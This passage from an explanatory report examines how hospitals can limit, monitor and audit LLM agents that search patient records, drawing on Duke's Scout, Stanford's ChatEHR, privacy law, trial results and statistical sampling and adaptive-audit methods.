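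Nobody has measured whether clinicians make better decisions with these logs. The study of death predictions had no comparison group without the log. Its three clinicians took a median of 1.2 minutes per review and rated the agent's prediction as defensible or better in 182 of the 216 reviews, although its 90-day prediction was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases. Those 33 cases account for 99 reviews, so even if all 34 unfavourable ratings fell among them, the clinicians rated a wrong prediction as defensible or better at least 65 times.

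The clinicians didn't know the outcomes, and death is hard to predict. In 20 of those 33 cases, at least two clinicians had predicted the outcome wrongly themselves. These ratings give no evidence that the log helped anyone catch an error, but they don't show that the clinicians reviewed the cases badly either, since a reasonable prediction can still turn out wrong. All the experiments used past records, and Bao and colleagues call for prospective studies of how clinicians use the log and whether it changes their decisions.

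## How can a hospital limit what an agent reads and check its choices?

An agent that reads more of a chart is less likely to miss an important record, but it exposes more private information. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user about a case in which almost 70 laboratory stains of a lymph node biopsy had failed to identify the type of cancer. ChatEHR, Stanford's system for asking a language model about a patient's chart, found a diagnosis from outside the hospital, which led to a definitive one. A system limited to Stanford's own records would probably have missed the outside diagnosis.

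Agents open many records they turn out not to need. Most of the records that o4-mini retrieved in Lee and colleagues' test were irrelevant to the question, and in more than half of their reviews, clinicians thought Decision2Care had taken an unnecessary step. Some of this is unavoidable because an agent often has to open a record to find out whether it is relevant. A hospital can still limit what the agent may read, and then check the choices it makes within those limits.

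### What the law requires when nobody knows the reading list

In the US, the HIPAA Privacy Rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient data they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit doesn't apply to treatment requests by a healthcare provider or to disclosures to a provider for treatment, such as when a doctor asks another hospital for a patient's whole chart to treat them.

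That exemption doesn't expressly cover using records inside one hospital, as most of these agents do. For such use, the hospital must determine which groups of staff need which categories of data, and it can give treating staff the whole chart if its policy justifies this. An agent working for a treating doctor could presumably have the same access, without anyone listing the records beforehand. An agent that checks bills would need a narrower category, such as the codes and notes from the visit being billed.

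Hospital staff can use the same agent for clinical care and for other work, but an access rule that suits care may be too broad for the other work. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines 80,465 tasks that staff at Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, gave to an agent called Scout. About 92.5% were for direct clinical care, and 4.3% were for research, administration, or quality and safety work. A language model assigned these labels from the prompts alone, so they don't establish which legal rule applied.

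The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, with no general exemption for treatment. The adequacy requirement matters too, because a limit that hid a prostate patient's PSA results would leave the agent with too little to answer the question. Necessity depends on the purpose, so a hospital could specify the patient, the question and the permitted types of record, then let the agent choose which of those records to read. Runtime retrieval may fit this rule better than sending the whole chart, as long as the agent stops retrieving records once it has enough to answer. The hospital must also be able to show that it complies, which is hard without a trace of what the agent retrieved.

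Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight once those rules take effect. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every record a medical agent opens, but a doctor needs at least a summary of what it searched. If she receives only a finished answer, she may not realise that the agent skipped the urology notes.

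### Which limits can software enforce?

A hospital shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to limit what an agent reads, because the model may not follow it and text inside a record can misdirect the agent. Software can refuse a request whatever the model writes.

One common limit restricts the agent to a single patient. Each Scout task concerns one patient's chart, and the agent keeps no memory between tasks. During a security review in early 2026, testers tried to extract data across patients and failed. The review also found that an early, standalone version of Scout relied on Duke's record system to control who could see which patient. Duke fixed this before the wider launch. An agent restricted to one patient can't look up similar patients the way MedAssist did. The loss of accuracy is probably small for a question about one person's history, but Yeh and colleagues didn't measure it.

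Read-only tools prevent an agent from changing the chart but don't limit what it reads. In the opinion piece *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) argue that agents should gather information and prepare work within set limits, while clinicians approve any high-impact action. They treat reading as one of the less risky actions, but it can still breach a patient's privacy.

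A hospital could require extra approval for sensitive records, such as psychiatric notes. Suppose a doctor asks why a patient's kidneys are failing, and only a psychiatric note mentions that the patient takes lithium, which can damage the kidneys. If the tool returns "nothing found", the agent may conclude that the patient takes no such drug. The agent in the ostomy case made a similar mistake when it answered zero after searching the wrong category. The tool should report that it has withheld some records, so that the agent can ask the doctor for approval. Even that message reveals that the patient has sensitive records, so some hospitals may prefer to show it only to the doctor.

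Bao and colleagues' withholding tests are the closest measurement of how blocking a type of record affects accuracy. Removing CT reports cut accuracy sharply, but removing the physical examination or vital signs made little difference. A hospital could run similar tests on its own past cases before it blocks anything. The results would depend on the question, since a record that adds little to an emergency diagnosis could be essential for planning a discharge.

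Developers can also limit the number of tool calls. In Lee and colleagues' test, limiting o4-mini to one request lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points when it could run code, but did not lower it when it couldn't. GPT-5.4's results in Lu and colleagues' study suggest that extra requests may achieve little late in a search.

A call budget is a crude way to protect privacy because one call might return a single blood test or sixty notes. A limit on the number of records or tokens would more closely track how much patient data the agent sees. Narrower tools would also do this, and they may be enough for routine questions. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the record database at Keio University Hospital in Japan through custom tools and gave it six infection-control tasks. The model was nearly perfect on the simple tasks but had more trouble with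 the complex ones.

### What happened when Duke shortened the time window

Scout's users can restrict a search by date, hospital visit or type of note. At first they could also choose the patient's entire history with one click, and 31.7% of tasks in May 2026 used this option. Duke phased it out by July and offered a two-year window instead. Users can still search the whole history, but they have to enter the dates themselves.

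The reason was mainly cost. The median task covering the full history cost $1.51 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. Users probably chose longer windows for harder tasks, so the window may not explain the whole difference.

Yeh and colleagues didn't measure whether the change affected accuracy. A two-year window is probably enough for many questions, but it could exclude the lowest PSA value of the man who had radiotherapy six years ago. A hospital that shortens the default window could test for this by running a sample of past questions with both windows and checking which answers change.

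### How Scout searches a chart

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation developed Scout, which Gao, Balu and colleagues describe in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. A language model called the orchestrator reads the request and plans the search. Simple questions take a fast path. If a question needs only the notes, for example, the orchestrator calls one agent to find the relevant passages and write the answer. Harder questions take a slower path, with separate agents for different types of data. If a doctor asks how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can first find when the drug was ordered and then look for blood tests from around those dates.

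Each claim in the answer has a citation. Clicking the citation opens an "evidence card" with the original passage or value, so the doctor can check the claim without searching the chart.

To save time, the software starts fetching a patient's data as soon as someone asks about that patient, before the orchestrator has planned the search. The agents' choices therefore limit what the models read, but not necessarily what the software copies from the record system. If the record system logs those early fetches, its access log could list records that no model received. For its privacy limits to cover the software as well, a hospital has to apply them before the fetching starts.

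### Did Scout miss more than people did?

Gao and colleagues tested Scout in a randomized trial with 20 staff from seven specialties. Each person completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with only the ordinary record system. Cases took an average of 6.03 minutes with Scout, including time spent checking its output, compared with 9.67 minutes without it.

Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which cases had been done with Scout. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.24. Accuracy and relevance were about the same. This is good evidence that staff can use an agent without missing more than they would by searching by hand.

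However, each case came with a template listing what to find, such as the tumour type, stage and past treatments for a meeting about a cancer patient. Because the agent didn't have to decide what mattered, the trial is weaker evidence about open questions, such as whether anything in the chart makes an operation unsafe. The trial also didn't compare Scout with a fixed pipeline, so it doesn't show that the agent's own choice of records produced the gain.

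Gao and colleagues also checked 187 claims from five patients' outputs by hand. An automated judge, GPT-4.1, had flagged 17 of them as unsupported by the chart, but the manual check found support for 11 of those. Two more were correct but lacked proper citations. The errors in the other four included misclassified symptoms and outdated information that newer records contradicted. A doctor who opened the evidence card would find the outdated claim in the cited record and might not think to look for a newer one, as with the old oncology letter in the invented case.

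### Faults that Duke found before the wider launch

By 6 August 2026, 2,635 people had used Scout on the charts of 37,002 patients. Duke opened it to 8,306 staff accounts in July, after an online course that took about 11 minutes. Testing in the preceding months had found two faults that ordinary use might not have revealed.

Scout originally checked for evidence only once, when the agent retrieving it ended its turn. If that agent failed partway through its work, Scout could, in rare cases, have gone on to write an answer with no evidence behind it. The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer. They also added two automatic tests that must pass before they release a new version.

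The other fault affected medication doses. In April, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread written dose instructions and added the doses up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such instructions could spot the error. Duke changed the task so that Scout copies medication details word for word and does no dose calculations, and later applied this rule to every Scout user. Limiting what the agent read or having it search longer would not have prevented the error, because it had found the right record.

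The security review also found that Duke needed a way to verify Scout's logs independently. The developers now send each prompt and response to a separate, protected logging system. This would help an investigator if a fault in Scout also affected its own logs.

### Stanford lets the user choose the records

In ChatEHR, the user picks the types of record and the time range before asking a question, and the software loads all the matching records into the model's context. If they don't fit, it splits them and processes the parts in parallel. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports a capacity of up to 20 million tokens. ChatEHR isn't runtime retrieval, because the model doesn't choose which records to open.

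A reviewer can easily tell which records the user selected, but users given the choice weren't very selective. After the September 2025 launch, about a third of sessions used every available type of data, and more than half included records from other organisations. Users may have had good reasons for this, as the lymph node case suggests, but a menu alone may do little to reduce exposure.

In about three months, 1,075 trained users held about 23,000 sessions. Shah and colleagues used an automated judge to check 719 summaries from that period and found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the chart) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted the chart) per summary. These rates may be too high, because when Gao and colleagues used the same judging prompts for Scout, more than half of the flags they checked by hand were wrong. They checked only 17 flags,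 though, so Stanford can't reduce its own figures by the same proportion.

In manual checks during ChatEHR's pilot, most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had performed an action, or the overall plan of care. Citations would make some of these errors easier to catch. Citations were still in development in June 2025 (Armitage, 2025), and Shah and colleagues later reported that some users had expected them.

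Stanford monitors its seven automations, which run fixed prompts on fixed types of data, more closely than it can monitor open questions. Each automation has a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have checked, and staff rerun the cases when a model changes. They also fetch some of the test patients' records again and compare them with the originals. This can reveal that a data feed has stopped working or that doctors have started recording something in a different place. Either problem could make an agent fail even if the model stayed the same, so the same check would be useful for agents that choose their own records.

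### The error that neither system counts

Neither hospital has reported how often its system leaves out something important in everyday use. Stanford's and Duke's judges both check the statements in a summary against the chart, so they can't find facts that the summary omits. The completeness scores in Duke's trial cover omissions, but only for 200 prepared cases, and Gao and colleagues leave a fuller study of omissions to future work.

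Omissions may be at least as common as invented statements. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), a review of AI rules, cites a study that found clinically relevant omissions in 47% of summaries written by GPT-4 and hallucinations in 42%, although the average potential for harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may omit less. But a hospital that counts only unsupported statements could conclude that its system is improving even if it still misses as many records as before.

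To measure omissions, a reviewer has to search the chart independently and compare her findings with the answer and the trace. If the agent never opened an important record, the hospital may need to change the agent's tools or limits, but wider access won't help if the agent opened the record and left it out of the answer.

### Should a person approve each request?

Human review can keep a record private only if someone must approve access before the agent reads it. But this could require many approvals, since tasks in *PhysicianBench* took an average of 27 tool calls. If a doctor spent ten seconds on each, approving them would take 4.5 minutes, more than the 3.6 minutes that Scout saved per case in its trial. The doctor would probably also start approving requests without thinking about them.

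Approval makes more sense for the few requests that fall outside the agent's normal limits, such as requests for a psychiatric note or for records from before the permitted period. The doctor then has a real decision to make, and the agent can explain what it is looking for.

Reviewing every answer protects the patient's safety more than their privacy. Both hospitals expect users to verify the output before relying on it. Their checks can catch a wrong number or a citation that doesn't support its claim, but are much less likely to reveal a record the agent never opened.

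It also depends on how carefully people check. In Duke's trial, participants rated their own performance 4.8 points lower on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, although the blinded physicians scored that work at least as highly as work done without it. This doesn't look like overconfidence, and Gao and colleagues suggest that people may feel less sure of information they didn't find themselves. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how often a clinician would accept a wrong answer. Every participant who used Scout also had its citations, so the trial can't separate the benefit of seeing sources from the benefit of the search.

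Reviewing a sample afterwards takes much less time and can include a full search of the chart. But it comes too late to help most of the patients affected, so it works best alongside the user's own check.

### What can a random sample show?

Suppose reviewers pick 300 of an agent's cases at random, search each chart, and find no missed record. The true rate of missed records could still be about 1%. If that rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

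- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no misses in 300 cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. At Scout's volume, that would allow for up to about 800 tasks with a missed record in eleven months. A single miss among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require 3,000 cases without a miss.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every miss. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 300 clean reviews rises from 1% to 1.25%. The sample must also be random. RadOnc-GPT's reviewers examined only disagreements with the reference labels, so their results can't give such a bound. User ratings aren't a random sample either. In Scout's pilot, users rated only 4.2% of the responses, and they often used a low rating to report a problem.

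Reviewing 300 charts is a lot of work but feasible. It would take about 48 hours if each chart took as long as a trial case did without Scout.

Duke uses much smaller samples to approve SmartTasks, its name for prompts that staff save for reuse. Before two to five people can share a SmartTask, it must succeed in more than 85% of at least five patient cases. If only five cases are tested, it must succeed in all of them, and its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Before a larger group of up to about 20 people can use it, reviewers must evaluate at least 30 runs. Even if none of 30 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

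These samples can catch a prompt that fails often but can't show that failures are rare. The small number of users limits the harm from a prompt that fails occasionally. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Of the 752 SmartTasks that people had used by August, only two had completed approval for use across the health system. That approval also requires continuing automated checks.

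### Directing reviews to the weak spots

An agent can have a low average miss rate and still fail often for one group of patients. If 5% of patients have scanned letters from other clinics, a random sample of 300 patients would include only about 15 of them. Even if reviewers found no misses among those 15, the miss rate in that group could be as high as 18%.

An experienced reviewer would probably look for such groups on purpose. After finding a missed letter, she would check more patients with letters and stop once she was convinced there was a problem. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this, because if she keeps testing as results come in and stops when they look bad, she will eventually find a "significant" fault even in a system that meets the standard.

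Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that does allow it. The auditor sets a minimum accuracy, q, that the system should reach in every group above a certain size. She then bets against the system, starting with a stake of 1. In the simplest version, she also picks a shortfall, δ, and multiplies her stake after each case:

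- if the system was wrong, by (1 − q + δ) ÷ (1 − q)
- if the system was right, by (q − δ) ÷ q

With q at 0.83 and δ at 0.20, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by about 2.18 and each right one by about 0.76. If the stake reaches 20, she concludes that some group falls below the standard. Six wrong answers in ten cases would raise the stake to about 35, which is enough, but five would raise it only to about 12, so she would have to continue.

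The threshold of 20 limits false alarms. If every group meets the standard, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however she picks the next case and whenever she stops.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language-model system that extracts details such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The data covered 81 notes and 28 categories. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories with no advance information about which ones they were. Across their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

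The method hasn't had a comparable test on an agent that chooses records. In such a test, a reviewer would have to search the chart for each case, whereas this experiment used existing annotations. A hospital could start with groups that past reviews have flagged, which for Decision2Care would include patients with sepsis or acute kidney injury.

An adaptive audit can't estimate the average error rate, because the auditor picks difficult cases. The method includes a second test to decide when the system can pass, but a pass is weak evidence if the auditor searched poorly for faults. In simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weakness. A hospital therefore needs random reviews to estimate how often the agent misses something, and adaptive reviews to find out which patients are affected.

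When either kind of review finds a fault, the hospital has to identify other patients the fault may have affected. Duke gives each SmartTask an identifier and logs every use with its response and citations, so staff can find everyone who used a faulty one. But SmartTasks make up only 19% of Scout's tasks. In the rest, people typed or pasted their own prompts, so investigators would have to search the logged prompts for similar requests, or rerun a sample of them after correcting the fault.
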